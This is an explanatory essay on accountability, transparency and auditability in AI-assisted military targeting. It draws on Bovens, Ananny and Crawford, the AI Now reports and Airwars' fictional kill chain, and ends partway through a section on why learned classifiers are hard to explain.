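# Algorithmic Accountability and Auditable Decision Logic in Military AI

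## What accountability, transparency and audit mean for a targeting system

Algorithmic accountability is the principle that people and institutions must answer for what their automated systems do. A system here includes the code, the data, the staff who act on the output, and the organisation that bought the software and set the rules for its use. The principle is hard to apply to military targeting. Armed forces now use software to find, rank and sometimes attack targets, and people outside the chain of command often cannot learn why a given building or person was selected as a target.

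AI-assisted targeting is well past the experimental stage. During operations against Iran in 2026, the US military used AI to help direct more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. That is roughly one target every three minutes. Task & Purpose confirmed that the declaration was authentic in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. In the same war, a strike hit a school in Minab, a case that tests most of the ideas below.

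### From data to strike

Armed forces had a written procedure for choosing targets long before they had machine learning. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the work into six phases, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the strike afterward, and many of the checks happen in the phase when staff develop targets. When analysts identify a possible target, they open an electronic folder for its intelligence, planning and legal material. Intelligence agencies may then vet the target, looking for signs that the analysts have misidentified it. Vetting is optional, and the agencies' doubts do not limit the commander's authority to strike. A board then validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Subordinate commands nominate it for attack, and the commander approves a ranked list.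 Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools, which the doctrine calls for them to update continuously.

A procedure like this leaves records almost as a by-product: a folder, a board's decision, an approved list. Software now does much of the work between those records. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive piece that the civilian-harm monitor made with the AI Now Institute, follows one fictional attack from start to finish. ("Kill chain" is military jargon for the steps from finding a target to striking it.)

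In the data collection stage, algorithms compare satellite images of a town and flag anything unusual. In a month they flag twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. In the surveillance stage, the military draws a virtual fence around the building, and software logs every phone that crosses it. One phone sends a text, and a program's translation of it includes the words "launching soon". The analyst on shift doesn't speak the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable, so the machine translation is accepted unchecked.

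At the identification stage, the system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo, and a risk model rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, the score at which the system classes a person as a member. An analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject that classification. The evidence includes machine-translated social media posts, six calls to members of the opposing army, and camera footage that places Christo near a base three times. The analyst reads only part of it and confirms the classification. Command signs off and sends a surveillance drone. At the target selection stage, image-recognition software labels the objects that four people are loading onto trucks as boxes or crates, and labels the people, by size and gait, as military-aged males. The analyst recommends a strike.

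In an ordinary chain a commander then authorises the strike, a crew or a munition carries it out, and staff assess the result. The US military's Maven Smart System, which has incorporated Anthropic's Claude model since late 2024, can generate and rank target lists and also review damage reports after an attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. US doctrine treats this assessment as a measure of effectiveness, which is not quite the same as checking whether the target matched its description in the target folder.

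Airwars built its story to show failure, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen, but it is useful for seeing how the steps in targeting connect. People make several decisions in the story, and nearly every one relies on something a machine produced a step earlier. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, made the same point in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, saying that the algorithms form a chain in which each has its own flaws and feeds the next. The story also depends on an earlier decision, by someone who doesn't appear in it, that seven was enough. Explaining why Christo became a target requires the whole decision logic, which consists of the data, the rules, the model outputs, thresholds like that seven and the human approvals.

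### Support systems and autonomous weapons

The software in Christo's story is a decision-support system, which analyses data and makes recommendations, while a person formally makes the decision. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Its sensors compare the surroundings with a general target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, so the user cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when. Most such weapons in use today attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and a human supervisor can usually intervene. Some go further, such as the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. According to Just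 Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, this munition loiters over an area in search of a target and can reportedly select and attack one without an operator.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's definition, in Directive 3000.09, resembles the ICRC's and is based on the operator's role rather than the machine's sophistication. That definition may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

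Autonomous weapons and decision support systems differ in how their errors lead to deaths, which matters for accountability. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it. When a support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is a safeguard, provided they can challenge the output. Speed weakens this safeguard, as does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a support system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice if the person approves its outputs passively. Some equipment can be switched between the two roles. The Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode,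 in which the operator engages the target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system does.

The retired US general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That is right in principle, but three minutes with Christo's file suggest how small the distinction can become in practice. Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that most scholarship has nonetheless concentrated on autonomous weapons and paid comparatively little attention to decision support.

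Neither label specifies how the software arrives at its output. It may follow a hand-written rule that anyone with the code can read, such as "flag any vehicle that visits a listed depot more than three times in a week". Or it may be a learned model, for which developers supply a large number of past cases and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. Nobody writes down the reasons for those outputs, and a person can't find them by reading the numbers. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces this change through the history of automation. Older programmed machines kept a logic that people could read and correct in the code, while systems built on machine learning derive their decisions from data, often as a "black box", whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose steps between them they can't follow. A system can be autonomous without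 learning, as a landmine is, and a fully learned model that ranks suspects may have no weapon attached.

### Giving an account

The word "accountability" is used loosely in politics. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared it to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposed a narrower definition. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its own conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens counts seven elements in this definition, including the relationship itself and the obligation, and would not call an arrangement accountability if any of them were missing.

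Scholars disagree about the last element, the possibility of consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens keeps it because without it the actor is merely sharing information on its own terms. He avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish anyone but still gets people redress, and an audit office exposes waste but leaves it to parliament to apply pressure.

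In a military setting, the forum might be a superior commander, an inspector, a court, a parliament or the public. The actor is always a person or an institution, because software cannot have obligations or suffer consequences. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC likewise holds that the humans who use a system must comply with the law and remain accountable for their decisions, whatever technical tasks they hand to a machine.

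Publication alone does not meet Bovens's test either. Accountability requires open information, but that information may not reach anyone with the duty or the power to scrutinise it. Kate Crawford and Mike Ananny later took the critique of transparency much further.

A US strike in 2024 killed an Iraqi named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. An official had spoken of 85 strikes in which AI helped with targeting. Airwars reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of them. Al-Rawi's brother received a letter of condolence, dated 29 January 2025 and signed by the then chief of staff of the US Air Force. It did not mention the circumstances of the strike or any process that would follow.

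Responsibility differs from accountability, though Bovens notes that French, German and Dutch, among other languages, do not have separate words for them. Whoever had the duty or made the choice is responsible, whether or not anyone asks about it. Legal liability is narrower than both: it exists when the facts meet the terms of a legal rule, and it brings punishment or compensation. An officer who approves a strike is responsible for it from that moment. She is accountable for it if an inspector can make her explain herself. She may explain herself fully and still not be liable, because the law judges her on the information reasonably available to her at the time. It is unsettled what the law should expect of her when that information is a machine's recommendation. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, noted in 2026 that published Australian doctrine did not yet state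 the standard for a commander in that position.

Responsibility for the result is also shared among the designers, the data suppliers, whoever set the threshold, the analyst and the commander. Each of them can plausibly blame someone else, which Blanchard and Bruun discuss as the "many hands problem".

### One warehouse, several kinds of visibility

Suppose software nominates a warehouse on the edge of a town as a weapons store, with a score of 0.86, above the threshold of 0.80. An officer approves the target, and an aircraft destroys the building, which turns out to have held flour.

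In the first hypothetical case, the software is a product called Caption. It puts a sentence next to each nomination, such as "Lorries came at night, and a phone with links to the enemy was present." Caption keeps no record, so a month later the investigator has only the officer's memory of the sentence. She cannot find out which images the model used or whether the lorries affected the score. Caption offers explainability, the capacity to give a person an understandable account of an output. But nobody can now check whether the account is faithful, meaning that it reports what caused the output.

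Now suppose the software is Ledger, which displays the score without a reason but logs everything. The investigator finds that the newest image was fourteen months old, that someone had lowered the threshold from 0.90 the week before, and that the officer had the file open for forty seconds. She can run the same version of the model on a fresh image and see whether the score falls, but she still can't say why the model produced 0.86. Ledger offers traceability, the ability to link an outcome back to the data, model version, settings and people behind it, and its time-ordered log is an audit trail.

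Ledger is far more useful for this investigation because its log shows the stale data, loosened threshold and haste behind what went wrong at the warehouse. But the officer using Caption at least had a claim she could dispute at the moment of approval.

Interpretability is a property of the model itself. A third product, Tally, adds up points (two for night traffic, three for armed guards, one for a fence) and nominates anything that reaches five. The officer can do the sum herself, so she does not need a separate explanation like Caption's, which a second program writes after the model has produced its score. She can also notice what the sum leaves out, such as any evidence of what the building contains.

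Transparency concerns whether information reaches outsiders. Ledger's maker could publish the training data, error rates and manual, and readers would learn a lot about the system without learning anything about the warehouse case. The log that explains that case might be complete and accurate but classified.

An audit checks a system against stated criteria. The auditor needs access to the evidence and some independence from the operators. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to undergo such an independent evaluation, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. By that definition Ledger could be auditable but Caption could not, however helpful its sentences. Besides logs, the auditor needs permission to read them and a standard to apply. She can check "no image older than 90 days" much more easily than "reasonable care".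 Her employer also matters because, according to Verma and colleagues, organisations rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, who do not regard such audits as credible and independent.

A competent audit can still leave everyone unaccountable. The investigator may establish that the image was fourteen months old and file her report, but be unable to make the command respond or get the threshold raised. The people entitled to know also need different things. The officer at the screen needs a reason she can challenge in the minutes she has, while the investigator needs the log. The owner of the flour may have no use for either, and want a true account from someone who has a duty to give it. For any system that proposes targets, someone therefore has to decide what must be visible, to whom, and with what power to act on it.

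## Crawford's account of algorithmic accountability

Deciding what must be visible, and to whom, assumes that visibility does some good. Kate Crawford, who studies the social and political effects of AI, and Mike Ananny, a communication scholar at the University of Southern California, examined that assumption in *Seeing without knowing*, published online in 2016 and in print in 2018. Nicholas Diakopoulos had already used the phrase "algorithmic accountability" in 2014 for journalists' investigations of black-box algorithms. Ananny and Crawford (2018) argued that seeing inside an algorithm is not enough, and they proposed what to hold accountable instead.

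They wrote about photo apps, online platforms and data brokers, not weapons. The military illustrations below extend their argument, except in two places where the examples from war are their own. The civilian and military fields are closer than they look, because suppliers work in both. The Intercept's *Drones, IBM, and the Big Data of Death* (2015) described IBM taking what it had learned from managing corporate data to military and intelligence customers.

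### The reasoning under attack

Ananny and Crawford reconstruct the case for transparency as three premises: seeing a system gives insight into it, that insight gives people the knowledge they need to govern it, and once they have that knowledge, the system becomes answerable. They summarize the argument as "observation produces insights which create the knowledge required to govern".

They trace this ideal to the Enlightenment, citing a 1766 Swedish law that gave publishers access to government records and Jeremy Bentham's view that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". They also trace it to eighteenth-century New York, where visibility served those already in power, because the law made enslaved people carry lamps if they went out after dark without a white person.

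They list ten limitations of the ideal, without grouping them or claiming the list is complete. Grouping them by the premise each one undermines makes the argument easier to test, though a few could fit under more than one premise. They also draw from each limitation a question that a better model of accountability should include. These questions are more useful for designing an audit than the limitations themselves.

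### Seeing without insight

An organisation can hide information by disclosing so much that the important parts are hard to find. This can happen by accident, but organisations with a duty to disclose sometimes do it on purpose, for example by answering a records request with hundreds of reams of paper. Crawford had encountered a version of this problem in the intelligence documents that Edward Snowden leaked. She wrote in her essay *Asking the Oracle* that there, documents lead to other documents and never to an easy answer.

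War can now produce more records than investigators can read. NPR reported in March 2026 that the United States and Israel had hit a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of their strikes on Iran. If each target's file ran to a hundred pages, a command could give investigators 100,000 pages for the first day alone and be fully transparent. Ananny and Crawford would ask how a system directs people's attention when there is too much to read. In a targeting audit, that means finding out which nominations the software put at the top of the analyst's queue and who picks the sample of cases the auditor opens.

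Even someone with an unobstructed view of a system may not understand it. The argument draws on education. Friedrich Froebel's kindergarten gave children objects to combine, and Seymour Papert's LOGO gave them a programming language, because people learn a complex system by changing its parts and watching what happens. An investigator who can only read the log of the warehouse strike sees a score of 0.86. If she can rerun the model without the lorries, she starts to learn what drove the score. Accountability therefore requires asking who can only watch a system change, who can experiment with changing it, and who decides which changes matter.

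War adds the difficulty that an analyst can see an enemy's digital representation in perfect detail and still understand very little about the person. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, describe fighting as increasingly a contest with a "one-dimensional, digital representation of the enemy".

Sometimes even the people who built a system cannot explain its errors. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with full access to the design could not say precisely where the fault lay, because of how learned models work. The military equivalent would be an image classifier that mistakes crates for rockets in one valley but not in the next. Reviewers could read all of its code and find no line responsible for the error.

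Ananny and Crawford ask whether anyone understands the system well enough to use it in a given environment, whether it needs more development time, and whether anyone should build it at all, rather than concluding that the engineers should try harder to explain it. This is the most demanding of their ten questions because the answer may be "no". In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI, Marijan (2025) describes a case where the question would matter, in which an army takes a reconnaissance system that performs well in Ukraine to a desert. She reports a proposal to confine each system to the domain where it was tested and to require a new certification before it moves to another.

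### Insight without the means to govern

Even if an auditor gains real insight into a model, that insight can become outdated. Source code, training data and test data show a system at one moment, but its settings, users and inputs keep changing afterwards.

Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to put AI at the centre of American warfare, is an extreme case of a system changing over time. The journalist Katrina Manson told The Wire China that the founding memo of 2017 defined it very narrowly, as computer vision for drone video. The Maven Smart System now runs in every US military command. Even an entirely correct audit of the 2017 tool would be of little use today. Ananny and Crawford want accountability to describe responsibility at different times and at different rhythms. In the warehouse case, somebody had to answer for the system on the day the threshold dropped, before anyone knew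 about the warehouse.

Professions also control who may look and who counts as competent to judge. Much professional work mixes written procedure with tacit skill, and full openness would expose how much depends on the skill. Outsiders with an interest can exploit the same uncertainty, as tobacco companies did when they used public scientific data to keep manufacturing doubt. An inspector who asks why an analyst accepted seven out of ten for Christo, the fictional target in Airwars' story, may be told that it was an analytic judgement, which is true but leaves her no way to question it further. A contractor may tell her that only its own engineers can interpret the test results. So an account has to cover how the organisation builds up different kinds of authority and specialised ways of seeing, including whose reading prevails, and why, when the analyst, the lawyer and the vendor read the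 same image differently.

Under the transparency ideal, members of the public must find and interpret information themselves, like shoppers comparing products. Ananny and Crawford call this a neoliberal model of agency, and they regard its fully informed, fully consenting participant as a fiction. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's brother, who received a letter of condolence but no explanation, could not have chosen a different targeting system. Even if US Central Command published all of Maven's documentation, he would still need an imagery specialist and a lawyer to understand it.

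This raises the question of whether the people a scheme relies on for oversight have the motivation, skills and associations to carry it out together. Marijan considers this question particularly relevant to military AI because states can specify what human oversight requires and train operators for it. Her version shifts the burden from the bereaved to the operators, which is an improvement but does not improve the position of the bereaved.

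### Knowledge without an answer

The third premise fails most clearly when disclosure does not affect powerful people. Shame works only on those who are vulnerable to it, and if a corrupt practice survives exposure, the public may become more cynical. Ananny and Crawford cite the data-broker industry, which has so far continued to operate despite calls for transparency.

In a harsher, military case, Daniel Hale, an intelligence analyst at Bagram Airbase in Afghanistan, worked in 2013 with a system that used mobile-phone metadata to locate people on a kill list. *Death by Data* (Fitzgerald, 2025) recounts that he later leaked documents about the drone programme because it so often killed the wrong people. One leaked Pentagon report found that nearly 90 percent of those killed in a five-month period were not the targets. Hale went to prison. Readers learned a great deal from the documents,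 but their publication did not oblige any commander to explain these deaths. When exposure fails in this way, Ananny and Crawford want a model of accountability to focus on the imbalance of power that the failure has revealed.

Disclosure can also hurt people. The organisers of the underground railroad depended on concealment, and openness would have helped the people hunting them. Publishing the whole file on Christo would expose the phone of everyone who walked past the community centre. Marijan warns that publishing how the classifier works could show an adversary how to poison its data. These last two harms fall on different people, and an army that refuses disclosure is likely to have the second in mind. Ananny and Crawford ask who risks suffering harm and who risks causing it, which makes it harder to refuse disclosure simply because it is dangerous.

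Ananny and Crawford found little solid empirical work to confirm that openness builds trust. People trust systems for different reasons, and designers may not trust their audience. Their example is Leonardo da Vinci, a weapons designer who withheld the details of his submarine because he expected men to use it "for assassinations at the bottom of the sea".

In a targeting cell, the danger is instead too much trust in AI, which Marijan warns in *Trust by Design?* leads to overreliance. A screen that displays an impressive accuracy figure encourages this. An account of accountability here should follow how confidence and suspicion spread, and which of these changes people need to know about. For example, it would help an officer to know that a neighboring unit has stopped trusting the software.

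The remaining limitation is a false choice between secrecy and total openness. WikiLeaks released its entire database of Afghan War Logs and accepted some redactions only when its journalistic partners demanded them. Snowden refused to publish his whole archive and let journalists he trusted decide what the public needed. Both broke official secrecy, but they had very different ideas of what disclosure was for. It is more useful to ask which kinds and degrees of visibility lead to the outcome one wants. After a strike, a cleared inspector could have the full log, a parliamentary committee could have the thresholds and error rates, and the family could have a true account of what happened. None of them wants everything made public, so "it's classified" does not answer their requests.

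### Looking across the assemblage

Ananny and Crawford view an algorithmic system as an assemblage of people, code, data and institutions that produce results together. They propose holding this assemblage accountable instead of the black box, which means examining the connections among its parts rather than the inside of any single one.

The method reflects a philosophical position drawn from pragmatism and actor-network theory, a school of sociology that studies people and objects as parts of one network. In this view, people reach truth through relations and disputes rather than by uncovering it inside a system. A reader can reject that theory of truth and still use the method.

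In the warehouse example, an investigator who looks inside the software finds a model and a score. She has to look across the whole system to find the supplier of stale images, the person who loosened the threshold, the workload that rushed the officer, and the purchasing office that never asked for a limit on the age of images. Every part may have worked as its designer intended.

According to Lawfare, US forces in Afghanistan began using Palantir's data platform in 2011 and, by combining separate sources, found that they had raided one location at least 20 times. No report of an individual raid could have shown this. The platform connected only data, whereas Ananny and Crawford would also ask who kept ordering the raids and how the organisation had failed to notice.

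Military scholarship has reached a similar idea in a different way. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, describes "distributed agency", in which personnel and machines share the ability to choose and act.

### Hearings and impact assessments

In an earlier legal paper, *Big Data and Due Process*, Crawford and the law professor Jason Schultz (2014) proposed that people judged by a data-driven process should have rights like those of a person before a court. Privacy rules mostly govern data collection, but Crawford and Schultz wanted to govern the judgement, since nobody collecting data can foresee what someone will infer from it with a later query.

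Crawford and Schultz built their proposal on three elements of American procedural due process: notice, an opportunity for a hearing, and an impartial adjudicator. Notice would cover what a system predicts about a person, what sources it uses and how to access the audit trail. At the hearing, the person could examine both the data and the logic. If security or trade secrets prevented this, a neutral data arbiter would examine them instead.

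More serious decisions would require more protection. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error together with the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including its costs. In a lethal strike, the private interest could not be greater. Yet notice and a hearing would be unworkable, because no commander will tell a man that software has nominated him as a target and invite his objections. *Big Data and Due Process* touches on a milder form of this problem with the US No Fly List, which involved state secrets and, by the legal scholar Danielle Citron's account, mislabelled about 1,500 travellers a week as terrorists.

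A record, a statement of reasons, and an adjudicator with no stake in the result all carry over to war, because none of them needs the target's presence. Separation of roles carries over too. Crawford and Schultz wanted the people who design the analytics kept apart from those who run them, much as a legislature is separate from the courts. Under that rule, whoever lowered the warehouse threshold could not also approve targets. But the oversight they proposed would cover only the fairness of the process, not the result, which a bereaved family will ask about first.

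*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a report that Crawford co-wrote for the AI Now Institute, proposed a procedure and timetable for public agencies. Before committing to a system, an agency would publish its definition of an automated decision system, disclose the systems it had or wanted, assess their likely harms, and plan how to give outside researchers access. The public would comment, and could challenge a deficient assessment before an oversight body or a court. Researchers would get access soon after deployment, for example within six months, and the agency would renew the assessment perhaps every two years.

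Reisman and colleagues take the assemblage view when they demand that agencies define "systems" more broadly than software, to include training data, the history of bias in the setting, and the way officials interpret outputs. They also explain why a single case is often the wrong unit to examine. An explanation of one "stop and frisk" search in New York would not have revealed that over 80 percent of the people stopped were Black or Latino men. Similarly, the file on one strike would not reveal that a threshold performs badly across a district.

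Crawford and her colleagues worried that agencies might treat impact assessments as a formality. Canada's federal government adopted a checklist-style version, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*. Public comment on a classified weapons purchase is hard to imagine, but a harm assessment before the contract, a clause in which the vendor waives trade secrecy over test results, and an independently funded reviewer with security clearance would all transfer fairly easily.

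Crawford's later book *Atlas of AI* (2022) takes up the military itself. It opens with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following people's cues. Machine-learning researchers tell the story as a warning that one can't be sure what a model has learned. Crawford adds that Hans's reputation needed validation from many institutions, including the military.

HASTAC's review *Kate Crawford's "Atlas of AI"* summarises her chapter on the state, which covers the Pentagon's effort under Defense Secretary Ash Carter to exploit commercial advances in AI, and Google's contract for Project Maven. Google's staff had not known how closely the work related to warfare. More than 3,000 signed a letter of protest, and the company withdrew. Crawford is troubled by the debate that followed, in which arguments about technical accuracy displaced the question of whether AI should have a place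 in warfare at all. This is a sharper form of the deployment question in *Seeing without knowing*. The question is also awkward for auditors, because an auditor who certifies a system's error rate has already accepted that the system should exist.

### The accountability surface

The closest military counterpart to this account is in another CIGI brief, Holland Michel's *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024). He adapts the computer security term "attack surface", which means the extent to which a system is open to hacking. His accountability surface is the degree to which the people involved in using force can be held accountable for undue harm. The public should want this surface to be large, unlike an attack surface, which a defender wants to keep small. For every new tool, he would ask whether its use will expand or contract the accountability surface.

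The idea replaces two yes-or-no questions, whether a weapon is autonomous and whether somebody can be held accountable. Even when someone is held accountable, it may be the wrong person, or the penalty may be only a verbal reprimand for a decision that killed several civilians. A tool can also make civilian harm rarer and still shrink the surface, if nobody is held accountable for the harm that remains. More human involvement does not guarantee accountability either. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have used a chart that spreads points of human contact across a weapon's life, and Holland Michel objects that adding more of them may make it harder to work out who is responsible.

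Harvard Law School's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict had raised a related complaint with its own concept of "war-algorithm accountability," arguing that talk of autonomous weapons leaves out the many other functions the same technologies can perform.

Holland Michel argues that the surface shrinks because an officer cannot fairly be blamed for an error she had no way to detect, nor can builders and testers who acted in good faith be blamed for a flaw that nobody knew about. The death then becomes a technical error for which no one is to blame. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence institute for Asia-Pacific security, takes the opposite view, that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and not from the technology.

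Holland Michel is persuasive about the officer at the screen, as the chapter is about everyone above her. Ananny and Crawford's question of whether a system is understood well enough to deploy applies to the person who decided to field a tool whose errors its users could not detect. It can be put to that person only if there is a record of who made the decision.

### What an auditor would still need

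An auditor would not know how to apply *Seeing without knowing*, because it contains no standard, test or threshold for failure. Ananny and Crawford call their alternative a sketch and leave its application as the next step. "How does confidence circulate?" is a good question, but it does not define failure the way a 90-day limit on images does.

The assemblage also has no obvious boundary. A targeting system connects to a satellite company, a procurement law and a training college, and an audit has to stop somewhere. Reisman and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a civil servant's use of a spell-checker should not trigger an assessment, but they leave each agency to set its own boundary. Holland Michel comes closest to a working method. Before deployment, the military would map every way the system, or a person using it, might fail and name the person ultimately responsible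 for each failure.

A deeper objection is that an assemblage cannot answer to anyone. Bovens's definition of accountability requires an actor, and a network of people and machines cannot appear at a hearing. Spreading responsibility across the whole network makes the "many hands" problem worse. Ananny and Crawford accept that any such model must settle what the account covers and who receives it, but they say much less about who must give it. The sensible use of their view is to identify the people and offices that owe an account, who must then be held to account through the ordinary system of duty and rank.

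They may undervalue technical access. The warehouse investigator would have got nowhere without the log, and their line that looking inside is "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient" could suit an official who would rather not show anything. They were arguing against too much faith in openness, which has never been a problem in military targeting. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discussed a war in Iran whose key details remained largely hidden from the public.

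Ananny and Crawford concede that access to code may be necessary to hold a system accountable, and they present the limits of transparency as starting points for accountability, not as reasons to abandon it. Reisman and colleagues thought that many systems could be analyzed without the source code, using only inputs, outputs and some simple information about the algorithm, and that agencies would often have to hand over training data or a record of past decisions. Looking across a targeting system requires more access than looking inside the model, since one must also request the threshold history, the contracts and information about staffing.

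They may also be too pessimistic about exposure, since they give examples of it failing but don't measure how often it fails. Reisman and colleagues describe how Palantir gave New Orleans police its analytics platform for free, which made it less visible to the city council. After journalists revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. Google similarly withdrew from Maven after its involvement became public. In both cases, unlike Hale's, the news reached people who could end the arrangement.

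### The need for a critical audience

Kemper and Kolkman (2019) take the point about readers further in *Transparent to whom?*, arguing that no algorithm can be held accountable, however open it is, without an informed audience willing to criticise it. Unlike Ananny and Crawford, they draw on two and a half years of fieldwork on eight cases of model use in government and industry.

The 2050 Calculator was a British government model of energy and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noted that very few people bothered to read the documentation. They also felt that publishing the code had made people less inclined to contest the results, because the "open-source" label had taken the place of scrutiny. This is the developers' impression, not a controlled comparison, but something similar could happen with military AI if a minister assured parliament that a targeting system was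 "fully auditable" and members then stopped asking questions about it.

Ananny and Crawford answer part of this. They ask about the motivation, skills and associations of overseers, which is already a question about an audience, and Kemper and Kolkman cite them in support. Neither pair explains how to recruit a critical audience. Such an audience isn't sufficient either, since Hale's readers were critical enough. To become a forum in Bovens's sense, an audience also needs a right to ask questions and some prospect of consequences.

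Military practice tends to limit the audience for transparency to insiders. A US-led political declaration on military AI, which 54 states had endorsed when Marijan wrote, asks for methods and data that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". In Kemper and Kolkman's other case, reviewers from the US Congressional Budget Office examined Pensim2, a British simulation model. They knew the technique well because they used the same kind of model themselves, which also made them unlikely to question it. Even one of Pensim2's own developers had no idea how some of its parameters had come about. An allied air force that runs the same targeting software would be as well qualified to review it as the Budget Office was to review Pensim2, but among the least likely to ask whether people should be ranked by score at all.

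Reisman and colleagues propose paying outside auditors, publishing a log of who gets access and on what basis, and letting affected communities suggest researchers who they feel represent them. A defence ministry could do the first two, with some redaction. The third would be harder in a war, because the affected communities mostly live in the country under attack.

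## Why the output of a learned model is hard to explain

An auditor with a security clearance, a complete log and the right to question everyone involved may still be unable to explain a model's output. In the warehouse example, the log showed the stale image and the lowered threshold, but not why the model produced a score of 0.86. People call this a "black box" problem, a phrase that covers several different obstacles. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three of them in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016).

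Burrell describes three reasons an algorithm can be opaque. The simplest is deliberate secrecy, when a company protects its product or a state its methods. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people can't read code and would learn nothing from its publication. The third, which interested Burrell most, is a mismatch between the mathematics of a learned model and the way people reason, and it remains even without the other two. One of her examples is a network that reads handwritten digits. A person might say that a figure is an 8 because it has two closed loops. The network does not divide the task into loops and bars, so an expert who can inspect the whole network will not find them there.

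A cleared inspector can overcome secrecy and a hired specialist can make up for lack of skill, but neither removes the mismatch. It helps to identify which obstacle applies, because a contractor could respond to a request for test results by saying that nobody can explain a neural network. That is roughly true, but it doesn't prevent the contractor from handing over the results.

Armies accept the mismatch because of the tasks they want done. *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article on opaque AI and the law of armed conflict, lists three conditions that push designers toward machine learning: they cannot anticipate every scenario, they cannot anticipate how an adversary will adapt, or people can do the task but cannot explain how, as with riding a bicycle. Recognising a vehicle from above largely fits the third condition, because nobody could fully explain how to do it even before machines were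 used for it.

### Inside a vehicle classifier

One example of a learned model is a network that labels vehicles in radar images. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes, by day or night and in any weather. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested such networks on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank and the ZIL-131 truck. The network receives a 128-by-128-pixel image as a grid of 16,384 brightness values.

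The first layer slides small grids of numbers, called weights, across the image. At each position it multiplies every brightness value by the weight over it and adds the results. A high total means the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, perhaps a bright spot beside a dark one. The next layer does the same to those totals, and so on through dozens of layers, with a simple operation between layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces ten scores, one for each vehicle, and a formula converts them into values that add up to one. If the T-72 gets 0.86, the network labels the image "T-72".

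ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network of roughly this kind, has about 50 million weights. During training, a program compares the network's scores with the correct label, calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and adjusts the weight to reduce the error. It repeats this with more images. The procedure rewards only correct labels, and nobody instructs the network to look for features such as a turret.

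Suppose an auditor opens the file of a network's weights to find out why it gave an image a T-72 score of 0.86. She sees that weight number 31,407,112 is −0.0183. The network uses that weight in labelling every image, and its effect depends on millions of others, so raising it slightly might increase the T-72 score for one picture and reduce it for another. With enough patience, she could do all the multiplications herself and arrive at 0.86. She would then know every step of the calculation but still couldn't give anyone a reason for the result, because a reason has to be much shorter than the calculation, such as "it has a turret and a long gun".

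Any explanation of an opaque learned model is post-hoc, meaning that someone constructs it after the fact, either with a separate method or by asking the model. The alternative is to choose an interpretable model from the start. The test of an explanation is whether it is faithful. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition, that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Since there is no record of the true reason to compare an explanation with, researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, by working out what else should happen if the explanation were correct.

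### Heat maps and shares of credit

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among parts of the input. Its most familiar form, the saliency map, colours the pixels of an image by how much they mattered to the output. One common method, Grad-CAM, makes a coarse heat map from the network's later layers.

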